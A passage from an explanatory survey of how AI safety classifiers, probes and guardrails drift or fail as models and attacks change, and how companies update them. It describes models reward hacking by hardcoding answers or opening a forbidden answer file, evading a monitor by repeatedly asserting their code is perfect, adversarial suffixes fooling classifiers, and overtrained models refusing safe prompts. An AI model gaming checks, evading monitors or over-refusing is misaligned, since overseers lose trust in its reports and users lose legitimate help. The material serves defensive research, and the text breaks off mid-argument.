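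Looking at many prompts together can reveal changes that no single prompt would. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare a series of attack prompts with each known method of attack and raise an alarm only if none fits. A version of their test that uses only a short run of recent prompts recognised 46% of unseen methods, while one that accumulates evidence over the whole series recognised 65%. Adding either version to an existing defence raised the share of otherwise successful jailbreaks sent for stricter review by 7 to 10 percentage points.

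Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitors the classifier's scores instead. He notes that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error message, because correct labels seldom arrive in time. His alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample, and it caught 87% of the shifts he constructed. Most of these shifts replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which should be fairly easy to spot. On mixed traffic like a real service's, false alarms became about five times as common until he recalibrated the alarm.

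### A mismatch on the first day

A detector can also fail before anything has changed. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained a classifier to recognise text about self-harm. They used 40,000 Reddit posts, labelling those from a forum about suicide as self-harm and those from a forum for teenagers as harmless. On held-out posts, the classifier was 97% accurate and missed 4% of the self-harm cases.

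They then ran it on 20,000 logged prompts and replies from language models at their company. Its accuracy rose to 99.35%, but it missed 64% of the self-harm cases, and only 30% of its flags were correct. The published percentages imply that the classifier caught 32 of 89 cases and raised 74 false alarms. Accuracy was high because almost everything in the logs was harmless, so even a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 99.56%.

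Zhang and Ren investigated two causes. The first was that text written by models differs from text written by people. When they used a language model to paraphrase the Reddit posts, the classifier missed 30% of self-harm posts, up from 4%. Their published examples show that a paraphrase could also shorten a post and drop details, so style may not explain the whole increase. The second was the range of subjects. The only harmless text in the training data was teenagers' conversation, while the logs covered whatever people ask a language model to do.

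To repair the classifier, the researchers collected its false alarms from the logs, had people check them, and added them to the training data as a third class. The retrained version missed 7% of the cases, and 82% of its flags were correct, which works out to 83 of the 89 cases caught and 18 false alarms. The new training examples came from the same company's logs as the test, so error rates might again differ on another company's traffic.

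*Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that thresholds can be wrong from the first day for the same reason. Even a regularly retrained detector needs its error rates measured on real traffic before launch, which takes work. Zhang and Ren could count the cases their classifier had missed because five people had independently labelled the logs, including the entries it had not flagged.

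## When the guarded model changes: detectors that read its internal state

A detector that reads text can keep working after a company replaces the guarded model, although it may work less well on the new model's replies. A probe, which reads the model's activations, depends more closely on the model because a new model computes different activations from the same words.

Developers accept this because probes add almost no computation. The guarded model has already computed the activations, so the only addition is the probe's own arithmetic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes recognised requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted language model did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put probes like these into Gemini.

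A probe can also catch more harmful text than a monitor that reads the text itself. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. To train the probe, the researchers ran more than a million labelled passages through Beam and collected the activations. The probe won't work on a model with a different number of activations. But the labels describe the text, so the developer can run the same passages through Beam's successor and train a new probe.

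Classifiers built on embeddings have the same dependence. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a whole text, often taken from the model's activations at the last token.

### How a fixed boundary fails

A linear probe computes a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations, and then converts it into a probability. It flags the text if *s* is above zero. Each text is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the points where *s* = 0 form a plane. Training sets *w* and *b* so that the plane lies between the harmful texts and the harmless ones. When the model changes, the points move but the plane stays where it was.

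Suppose harmful texts score about +2 and harmless ones about −2. A new model adds the same vector *d* to every activation, which changes every score by *w*·*d*. If *w*·*d* is −3, harmful texts now score about −1 and harmless ones about −5. The probe flags nothing at its old threshold. The two groups are still as far apart as before, so a threshold of −3 would separate them.

As with the malware detector, AUC (ROC-AUC) would not reveal this failure. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Subtracting 3 from every score doesn't change their ranking, so a probe can keep an excellent AUC while catching no harmful texts at its old threshold.

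Other changes make the probe worse at ranking texts. The direction from the harmless cloud to the harmful one may turn by an angle *θ*. If both clouds are round and equally spread out, the distance between them along the old *w* shrinks to cos *θ* times its former value, which is 87% at 30°, half at 60° and zero at 90°. An update could also move each text in its own random direction, which would scramble the scores. A large turn requires a new probe, because a new threshold only corrects a shift common to all texts.

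### Noise added to embeddings

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes for a classifier of toxic comments in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They computed embeddings for 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and trained a linear classifier on them. Then they froze the classifier and disturbed the embeddings of the test comments. At a disturbance of size 0.02, which they describe as about one degree, AUC fell from 85% to 50%. Disturbances below 0.01 hardly reduced it.

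The classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own verdict, gave little warning. Mean confidence fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. Confidence depends on how far a score is from zero, so it can stay high even when noise reverses the verdict. If noise moves a score from +3 to −3, the classifier goes from 95% confident that a comment is toxic to 95% confident that it is harmless. A team that monitored average confidence could easily miss the failure, so Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every model update and testing it on labelled examples.

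However, the researchers simulated the disturbances by applying random noise, a fixed shift or a rotation to stored embeddings, and never compared two versions of a real model. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that the size of real drift is unknown.

"About one degree" is also wrong for the random noise, which adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates. The noise's total length is about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6. Since the embedding has length 1, the noise turns it by about 31°. The fixed shift, a single vector of length 0.02, does turn it by about 1°. But a fixed shift changes all the scores by nearly the same amount and should barely affect AUC, so the collapse that the paper reports for this version is hard to explain. The experiment is good evidence that a broken classifier can remain confident, but it only weakly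 supports the claim that small updates break classifiers.

### Real successor models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes on real successor models. He trained the probes on four base models, using 450 prompts that pair alarming but safe questions ("How can I kill a Python process?") with similarly worded unsafe ones. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a reasoning model that developers had made by training the same base further. The reasoning model had been trained on text written by a stronger model.

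The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, yet AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the change was −0.015 to +0.053. Under the cosine rule, even a 35° turn lowers a probe's AUC only from 0.93 to about 0.89. For the reasoning models, the old probes did slightly better than the rule predicts, probably because part of the turn was in directions orthogonal to *w*.

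The threshold transferred less well. On the second set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts when applied to the reasoning models, although AUC on that set had changed by at most 0.042.

These results also cast doubt on Sahoo and colleagues' claim that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to separate from harmless text. When Tsatsos trained new probes on the successors, each scored higher than the probe on its base model. Sahoo and colleagues compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a tuned model of 4 billion, so size may explain the difference they found.

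Moving a probe to an unrelated model takes more work. For each of 30 pairings of six models, Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 neutral sentences through both models, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations and applied it to the probe. On three tasks whose labels depend only on the prompt, the simplest probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over guessing, measured as AUC above 0.5.

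The probes did worse at predicting sycophancy, defined here as a model changing its answer to agree with the user. The simplest probes fell from an AUC of 0.78 to 0.71, and another common type fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Part of the problem is that a prompt that makes one model give in may have no effect on another, so the correct labels differ between models, and rotating the probe cannot fix that. Alpman and Altun say that retraining on the new model takes few resources and is usually preferable when the original labelled texts are still available.

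### Training a model against its probe

Ordinary updates do not aim at the probe. A developer can, however, use a probe's score to train the model, in the hope that the model will stop doing what the probe detects. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tested this in September 2026 on two models that readily comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed. Each of the 50 training steps worked as follows:

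1. The model writes replies to harmful and harmless prompts.
2. A probe in the model's nineteenth layer scores the activations at each token of the replies.
3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty max(0, 1 + *s*), which disappears once a token's score *s* is at or below −1. A second penalty limits changes to ordinary answers.
4. The probe either stays frozen or trains further on the current model's activations for a fixed set of 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies.

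With the frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero but the model kept helping with harmful requests. Its harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how useful a reply is to someone asking for something harmful. Training had shifted the harmful and harmless activations in the same direction across the probe's fixed plane, until the probe stopped flagging harmful text. A newly trained linear probe could still separate the two groups, with an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

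The refreshed probes rotated by up to about 90° and tracked the activations as they moved, and replies became much less harmful. Fitting a new probe from scratch at every step worked about as well. Refreshed probes also raised a third model's score on a test of honesty under pressure. Qwen3-14B went from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

A low probe score does not guarantee a good answer. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The models selected for testing refused outright in at most 1% of their replies, and many replies, especially Mistral's, were garbled.

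### Scoring with a frozen copy

Refreshing the probe during training made the models less harmful, but it did not keep the original probe reliable as a monitor. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, repeated the experiment at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Training against refreshed probes cut harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama. The original probe's AUC on the retrained models fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on Mistral and 0.52 on Llama, a loss that a new threshold would not have fixed. In a longer run on Mistral, the AUC fell to 0.30, so the probe usually ranked harmful replies below harmless ones.

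Their alternative, published in November 2026, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training. The model in training writes a reply, the frozen copy processes the text, and the copy's activations supply the harm score. Training then makes replies with low scores more likely. Because the copy never changes, the model can lower the score only by changing what it writes.

This reduced harmfulness to 0.01 on both models, and the original probe still had an AUC of 0.84 on Mistral and 0.85 on Llama. The table compares how different kinds of training affect an old probe. The two studies used different test prompts, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

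| Model and further training | Turn in the direction of harm | Old probe's AUC before | Old probe's AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained as a chat model (Tsatsos) | 17° | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained as a reasoning model (Tsatsos) | 35° | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B, scored by a frozen copy (Fel and colleagues) | about 50° | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B, trained against refreshed probes (Fel and colleagues) | up to 62° | 0.87 | 0.64 |

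Under the cosine rule, the third probe would have fallen to about 0.77, so the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

Fel and colleagues also tested a version without a frozen copy. They took the score from the current model's activations and refitted the direction after every update, but used the score only as a reward for the finished text. The original probe did equally well, at 0.84 and 0.85, so freezing the copy does not fully explain why it survived. The damage came from letting training adjust the activations directly to lower the score.

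They found the same pattern when Qwen3.5-9B learned to solve number puzzles while it had access to a forbidden answer file. Adjusting the activations through the probe cut the original probe's accuracy at recognising attempts to open the file from 98% to 57%. When the probe's score served only as a reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. All of these methods stopped the cheating.

However, models trained with the frozen copy refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts, compared with 2% to 10% for those trained against refreshed probes. In longer runs, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which received low harm scores. The copy protected the activations used for scoring, but training could still exploit the score by changing the text. The harmfulness experiments also used only one run per setting, on fairly small models.

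### Monitors left out of training

Training against one monitor and keeping another back as an independent check does not always work. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, training against a probe in layer 19 also damaged the original probes in other layers, from about layer 6 onwards, although none of those had supplied a training signal.

Monitors that read text can degrade too. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems that it could cheat on by writing the expected answers into its code. They penalised it for looking suspicious to one monitor and tracked several others. Training against a probe made the language-model monitors worse at telling cheating from honest work, and training against weak language-model monitors seemed to do the same to the probes. Training against a strong language-model monitor tended to improve the other monitors. Most monitors lost a little accuracy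 even without a penalty, perhaps because the model's behaviour changed as it learned to cheat.

In one run, the model learned to evade a weak monitor by stating hundreds of times that its code was perfect. A stronger monitor, not used in training, then gave higher suspicion scores to honest solutions too, because they contained the same claims. Its AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes in these experiments always took their activations from a frozen copy of the starting model, so their loss of accuracy must have come from the changed text. These runs covered one small model and one kind of task, with wide margins of error, so they show that held-out monitors can degrade but not how often.

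### What to freeze and what to refit

Freezing a probe doesn't guarantee that its scores stay comparable if the model that supplies its activations changes. Freezing that model too keeps the scores comparable, even when the model in use changes.

A complete frozen copy is useful in training but expensive as an everyday monitor, because every conversation has to pass through a second model. This removes the main advantage of a probe. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring with a comparably capable model can double the cost. The copy also processes only the text, so it cannot detect anything the new model computes but does not write down. A developer who wants to know whether the new model is about to give in to a user needs that model's own activations and new labels based on its behaviour.

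For most upgrades, a developer can run a stored set of labelled texts through the new model before release. If the old probe's AUC has held, a new threshold may be enough, as long as the developer also measures both error rates. If AUC has fallen, Fel and colleagues suggest trying a new linear probe first, then a nonlinear one, then another layer and finally a separate model. In their language-model experiments, a new linear probe recovered most or all of the lost accuracy, even where training had ruined the old one.

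## How a guardrail is updated in use, and the failures it never learns of

A developer who replaces a model knows the date in advance and can refit the probes before release. New attacks come without warning, so a company can respond only after someone notices that the guardrail is failing. The company then has to confirm the failure, make training examples or new rules, retrain or edit the guardrail, test it and release the new version. This cycle is an update loop. Its update latency is the time from when a failure first appears to when a safeguard that handles it is released.

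Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, runs such a loop for a guardrail it sells to other companies. Ming and colleagues, some of whom work there, call the system SESG, short for Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails. The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. It labels a request, alone or together with its reply, as harmful or harmless and gives a reason.

### From a customer's complaint to a new version

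One of Sangfor's updates concerned gambling. The guardrail had never been trained on the subject, and it let through requests such as a question about which betting system for the dice game Sic Bo was more scientific. On Sangfor's gambling test set, it caught 43% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones.

SESG starts an update in response to either a new jailbreak technique or a category of harm that the guardrail has not learned. Security staff find new techniques through their own attack exercises, customer feedback, research papers and online forums. New categories are harder to spot because the wording of the requests is ordinary. Customers report most of them, as when a bank notices gambling requests getting through.

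SESG also searches live traffic for subjects that are missing from the training data. It computes a novelty score for each conversation *x*:

*s*(*x*) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x*′))].

Here *φ* turns a text into an embedding, and the sum runs over the ten training examples *x*′ closest to *x*. The score is near zero if the training data contains similar texts and rises as the closest ones become less similar. SESG sets its cut-off so that only 1% of the training examples would exceed it when compared with the rest. It groups the conversations above the cut-off by subject and passes a group to the security staff once it contains at least 30 conversations. The staff decide whether the group represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise.

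When staff confirm a failure, they write a description of it and attach at least 30 examples. For gambling, the description separates coaching someone to bet from discussing gambling as a social problem. Three automated agents built on language models then take over:

1. The generation agent writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a jailbreak technique, it works out rewriting rules and applies them to plain requests whose labels Sangfor already knows. For a new category, it imitates the staff's examples and keeps the harmless ones on the same subject, so that the guardrail cannot simply learn to block every mention of gambling.
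2. The validation agent checks the labels against the staff's description and sends faulty examples back. It then runs the current guardrail eight times on each remaining example. If the guardrail is wrong even once, or its average confidence is 0.8 or less, the example counts as hard. The agent keeps all the hard examples and a fraction of the easy ones.
3. The routing agent trains a new version and measures its F1. An F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, with no drop of more than 5 points on any earlier one, leads to release. A score below 90 sends the job back to the generation agent. Anything in between leads to a further stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed threats more heavily than false alarms.

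If a threat fails twice, a person takes it over. Confirming the trigger and taking over failed cases are the only two points where people act in the loop. Slightly simplified, the update formula is

*v*ₙ₊₁ = Train(*v*ₙ, Filter_*v*ₙ(Validate(Gen(*E*ₙ)))).

*E*ₙ is the staff's description with its examples, and *v*ₙ is the guardrail now in use. The filtering step selects the next version's training data based on the current version's mistakes. According to the paper's fuller description, each round starts again from the original base model and trains on the examples kept from every round so far, although the formula suggests that training continues from the current weights. Restarting from the base model makes a bad version easy to discard, and reusing the kept examples keeps earlier threats in the training data.

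| Step | Who or what does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Customers, security staff or the novelty score | Outside the count |
| Confirm it and prepare the examples | Security staff | About 2 hours |
| Write the training examples | Generation agent | About 5 hours |
| Check and thin out the examples | Validation agent | About 3 hours |
| Train the new version | Routing agent | About 6 hours, plus 8 if it needs the extra stage |
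| Review before release | Sangfor | Apparently outside the count |

The total is 16 to 24 hours per threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff labelled the examples and retrained the guardrail by hand. After the gambling update, the guardrail caught 99% of the harmful requests in the test set and flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones.

Some updates mainly reduce false alarms. The old guardrail already caught 97% of harmful requests disguised as role play, but it also blocked 67% of harmless role play. The update cut that false alarm rate to under 2% and left the catch rate almost unchanged.

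From April to June 2026, fifteen new threats required an update, and SESG closed fourteen of them in about two months. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text, which the models that write SESG's examples handle poorly. Sangfor's staff had previously closed at most three or four threats a month. Each update now takes about a fifth of the time, but the number of threats closed per month has only roughly doubled. Ming and colleagues explain that the pace now depends on how quickly threats surface and updates pass release review.

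### What Sangfor's figures leave open

The 16 hours are counted from when staff start to confirm a threat, so the full update latency is longer. Suppose a new kind of harmful request appears in three conversations a day and the novelty score picks up every one. The group takes ten days to reach 30 members. If SESG then finishes in 16 hours, the guardrail will have been failing for almost eleven days. A customer's complaint could start the process sooner, but staff would still have to find 30 examples.

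The test sets come from failures that Sangfor had already found, both harmful requests that the guardrail let through and harmless ones that it blocked, so they cannot measure how many other failures remain. The scores that determine release also appear to be the ones the paper reports as results. If so, every released version clears 95 because release requires it.

Comparisons with other companies' guardrails are harder to interpret. One of the new categories covers false claims about which country a place belongs to, such as a question about hot pot that assumes Chongqing is in South Korea. SESG's final version has an F1 of 99 on this category, and Llama Guard 3 has 1. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules that apply where its customers operate, so the gap probably reflects a difference in policy more than in ability.

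Better evidence comes from three published jailbreak methods that SESG did not use for training. These test sets contain only harmful requests, so they can't measure false alarms, but their F1 scores convert directly into the share of requests caught. Between the guardrail's first version and its last, that share rose from 60% to 89%, from 70% to 94% and from 56% to 86%. The guardrail had therefore learned something general about each technique.

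SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges. An attacker who spreads a request over several messages is outside its scope.

### Changing the rules instead of the weights

SESG retrains the guardrail's weights. A company can instead leave the weights alone and change the text the guardrail receives. *LiSA*, by Kim, Miculicich and colleagues at Google and Seoul National University (2026), does this by attaching a memory of written policies to a frozen model.

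During the day, the guardrail allows or refuses requests and users report its mistakes. Overnight, a larger model turns those reports into general policies, for example that a professional bound by confidentiality may still share public information. When similar cases have opposite labels, LiSA adds narrower rules, for example that coworkers may share information for routine coordination but not a client's insurance details without a clear need. The next day, software finds the policies most relevant to each request and adds them to the guardrail's prompt.

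One mistaken report could become a policy that affects hundreds of later decisions, so LiSA withholds a general policy until enough evidence supports it. It counts *s* cases that agree with the policy and *c* that contradict it, then computes

confidence = the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*).

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible accuracy of the policy is given those counts, if all accuracies were equally plausible at first. The true accuracy has a 95% probability of being above the distribution's 5% quantile. LiSA uses a policy only if that quantile is at least 0.55.

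With no contradictions, the formula reduces to 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)). One supporting case gives a confidence of 0.22, four give 0.549, which is just too low, and five give 0.61. With one contradiction, seven supporting cases are needed. The ordinary success rate would be 100% after either one case or fifty, so it could not distinguish little supporting evidence from a lot.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of privacy questions and harmful agent tasks. The frozen model alone had an average F1 of 81.8, and LiSA reached 96.2 after the last simulated day. When the researchers reversed the labels of a fifth of the reports, LiSA scored 91.7 with its confidence requirement and 85.4 without it. With correct reports, removing the requirement lowered F1 by only 0.3 points, so the requirement mostly limits the damage from bad reports.

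At the end of each day in the simulation, LiSA received every case that the guardrail had got wrong, with the correct label unless the researchers had deliberately reversed it. Real users would report far fewer errors. They would mostly report harmless requests that were blocked, because someone who obtained a forbidden answer has no reason to complain, and a person whose data an agent leaked may never find out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may also arrive late or share the same errors.

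Uber relies much more on human review. *Persona Guardrail* describes how the company protects its customer-facing agents with one shared language model and a separate set of lists for each agent. The lists describe the requests and replies that the agent should allow or block. Uber's engineers also tried training a classifier on examples for each agent, but it got worse when an agent's job changed and needed periodic retraining. The current system needs only a new version of the lists:

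1. An engineer copies the current lists and edits the copy. A program can suggest edits but cannot approve them.
2. The new version has to pass tests on clear-cut cases, on attacks and on samples of live traffic. The engineers keep the examples that prompted the edit out of these tests.
3. A person who did not write the change reviews it.
4. The new version runs in shadow mode, where it judges live traffic but blocks nothing. Engineers examine the cases where its verdict differs from the current version's.
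5. The new version starts to block messages in a limited rollout. If it causes problems, the engineers restore the old lists.

In Uber's benchmark, one round of edits to the allowed lists reduced the false negative rate from 9.9% to 4.7%, while the false positive rate stayed at about 3.6%. The engineers had studied the guardrail's mistakes on the same benchmark before editing, which probably makes the result look better than it is, although they also report a check on held-out examples. Uber says the two rates are below 2% and 1% in production.

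Almost all of the gain came from detecting requests outside an agent's job, such as a banking question put to a travel agent. Detection of these rose from 83.3% to 93.5%, while detection of attacks rose only from 96.8% to 97.0%. Attack detection had little room to improve, but the difference also fits what a list can do. Better wording clarifies the boundary of an agent's job, but it is less likely to help a small model decode a request written as a system of equations, one of the disguises that Sangfor handled by retraining.

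### What Anthropic and OpenAI describe

Anthropic updates its classifiers by editing a text called the constitution, generating new examples, and retraining the classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the February 2025 paper that introduced the first version of these classifiers, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they could "rapidly adapt to new threat models through constitution updates". An edit takes effect only after retraining, so the process resembles SESG more than LiSA.

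Some failures require a new design. The first version's output classifier examined only the model's reply, and retraining could not have given it the user's prompt. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that jailbreaks had evolved to exploit weaknesses that its researchers had not identified. The new system, which reads both sides of the conversation, followed in January 2026, eleven months after the first. By then, according to Cunningham and colleagues, human attackers had spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that reliably extracts detailed answers to all the forbidden test questions. Because this was a research project, the eleven months are a poor guide to how long Anthropic takes over a routine update.

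Anthropic includes speed of response in its case that its safeguards are adequate. In a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter level of protection aimed largely at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it describes noticing universal jailbreaks and responding to them rapidly. It acknowledges that protection is weaker against threats that need relatively little guidance from a model. A quick update can cut off someone who needs weeks of help, but it comes too late if a single answer was enough.

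OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff observed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

That update loop changed both the model and the checks around it. The pause also prevented further failures during the work. A company can pause an internal model more easily than a product that millions of customers use, where it usually has to repair the guardrail while attacks continue.

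### What each day of delay costs

Suppose a new technique produces 1,000 attacks a day. The guardrail catches 20% of them before an update and 95% afterwards, so it misses 800 a day and then 50 a day. If the update latency is *L* days, the number missed over 30 days is

800*L* + 50(30 − *L*) = 1,500 + 750*L*.

| Update latency | Calculation | Attacks missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 800 × 1 + 50 × 29 | 2,250 |
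| 14 days | 800 × 14 + 50 × 16 | 12,000 |
| No update | 800 × 30 | 24,000 |

Each day of delay adds 750 missed attacks. The formula has no term for whether the safeguard is in the main model or separate from it, so a company that could retrain its main model in a day would miss far fewer attacks than one that took two weeks to update a separate guardrail, assuming both updates worked equally well.

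In practice, a runtime check is usually quicker to change than a large model. Sangfor can retrain its small guardrail in six hours on eight graphics processors, and Uber can release new lists without any training. Retraining a large model takes more computing, and the developer has to test everything else the model does. But a guardrail that nobody updates still belongs in the bottom row of the table.

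The formula also shows why speeding up only part of the loop can help less than expected. If Sangfor noticed a threat immediately, cutting manual work from 90 hours to 16 would reduce the misses from about 4,310 to 2,000, or by more than half. If it took ten days to notice the threat, the same cut would reduce them from about 11,810 to 9,500, or by only a fifth.

The example assumes that attackers keep using the same technique. If they switched to an equally effective new one every week and each update took two weeks, they would have dropped each technique before the update against it arrived. The company would still miss 24,000 attacks despite updating constantly.

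### Why true labels rarely arrive

An update loop can begin only if someone learns that the guardrail was wrong. A missed attack looks like any other approved conversation in the logs, so someone has to read it and recognise the harm. There are far too many approved conversations to read them all.

Suppose the 1,000 daily attacks arrive among a million conversations. Before the update, the nearly one million approved conversations include about 800 harmful ones. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of them at random will find 0.8 harmful ones on average and has a 45% chance of finding none. To collect the 30 examples that SESG needs, reviewers would have to read about 37,500 conversations. At a minute each, that would take 625 hours before a 16-hour update could start.

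Companies can search for missed failures more efficiently by reading the conversations that scored just below the threshold. This finds harmful conversations that the guardrail almost flagged, but not those that scored far below the threshold.

Uber uses a stronger language model to do much of the reading. The model receives the agent's lists and a sampled message, but not the guardrail's verdict, and classifies the message as acceptable or not. People then review the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, because both may make the same mistake.

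*Persona Guardrail* also warns against treating the share of blocked messages as an error rate. Suppose a guardrail blocks 200 messages a day in both January and June. In January, 150 of them might be attacks, but in June only 50, with the other 150 coming from innocent users. A chart of blocked messages would stay flat while both kinds of error rose. Disagreements between the version in use and a version in shadow mode also don't show which version is right, though they help find cases to investigate.

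### An alarm that needs no labels

Leong uses the term "silent failure" for a loss of accuracy that produces no error message. He notes that periodic testing may take days or weeks to reveal one. His alarm compares a classifier's recent scores with a reference sample, and it can respond sooner because those scores are available immediately.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how far the two sets of scores differ:

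*D* = the largest value of |*F*_recent(*x*) − *F*_reference(*x*)|.

*F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 70% of recent scores are, *D* is at least 0.25. The alarm goes off when *D* exceeds a threshold, which Leong chose by running the system 50 times on unchanged traffic.

In the main experiment, Leong used the first 100 or 200 scores of each stream as a fixed reference window. Any attacks already under way during that window therefore become part of the alarm's baseline. For long-running services, Leong recommends a rolling window instead.

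With a window of 100 scores, the alarm went off about 40 prompts after the shift on average. All 800 test runs eventually produced an alarm, so the failures in this experiment were false alarms rather than missed shifts. Leong excluded 13% of the runs from his count of detections because the alarm had gone off before the shift or had also gone off on unchanged traffic.

An alarm does not show that the classifier has become less accurate. Most of Leong's shifts replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the scores would have changed even if the classifier had labelled everything correctly. Harmless changes can also set off an alarm. When he mixed in ordinary traffic from other sources, creative writing was the main cause of the extra false alarms.

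The lack of an alarm does not show that the classifier is working, either. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with endings that a program had optimised to fool one of his classifiers. The endings lowered scores that were typically at least 0.95 to about 0.01, similar to the scores of harmless prompts. The alarm missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs.

This test was small, its runs reused the same 22 prompts, and the software cut the optimised ending off four of them. Even for Llama Guard, which still scored most of these prompts as harmful, the alarm went off in only 14 of 40 runs. But the reason for the failure applies beyond this test. An attack on a classifier succeeds by making it score harmful text like harmless text, so a successful attack may leave little for a score monitor to detect.

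Rare attacks are also hard to detect. In one of Leong's simulations, the alarm detected four out of five shifts only when at least 20% of the traffic changed. The 1,000 attacks in a million conversations are 0.1% of the traffic. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a change affecting 4% of the traffic after about 930 prompts, but that is still 40 times the share in the example. Its reliability is also uncertain, because in one run on varied harmless traffic it gave false alarms almost every time, while in another it was nearly unaffected.

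A second classifier can reveal some of the failures that a score monitor misses. Leong looked for prompts that two classifiers scored very differently. Of 49 optimised prompts that his main classifier passed as safe, comparison with Llama Guard exposed 37, and comparison with another small classifier exposed 46. This method requires a second score for every message, and it fails when both classifiers make the same mistake. Leong also optimised prompts against two closely related classifiers at once. Of the 13 prompts that both classifiers had flagged as harmful before optimisation, 6 got past both afterwards.

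He also found that a monitor can fail silently without being attacked. Some monitors are reasoning models, which generate hidden text before they answer. To save money, an operator may limit how many tokens the model can generate. With a limit of 16 tokens, the models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro used all 16 on hidden reasoning and returned no score for any of 100 prompts. With a limit of 500, they returned a score for at least 99.

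Leong's software had recorded each blank answer as a score of 1.0, so at first these models seemed to flag everything as dangerous. Software that recorded blanks as safe would have let every attack through, again without an error message. Unlike a missed attack, this failure is easy to find, because an operator can count the blank answers without knowing the true labels.

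## What no finite set of checks can do, and what updating adds

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and in June NIST presented the proof as a reason to replace "one and done" security with constant monitoring and updates.

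For Vassilev, guardrails include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and protecting the network it runs on. His argument therefore applies to both training-time safeguards and runtime checks, and gives no reason to prefer either.

### Gödel's theorem applied to prompts

In 1931 Gödel proved that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros. But most strings of a million digits have no pattern, so any program that prints such a string has to be about as long as the string itself.

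In Vassilev's notation, a policy Π determines which prompts an organisation blocks, and Γ is the set of prompts it forbids. Γ is infinite because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. A checker *C*(*T*, *p*) returns 1 if *p* is a valid proof of the true statement *T*. The theorem is that every checker has some true statement *T* for which *C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1, whatever the proof *p*. The argument has five steps:

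1. Take a large number *n* and let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt.
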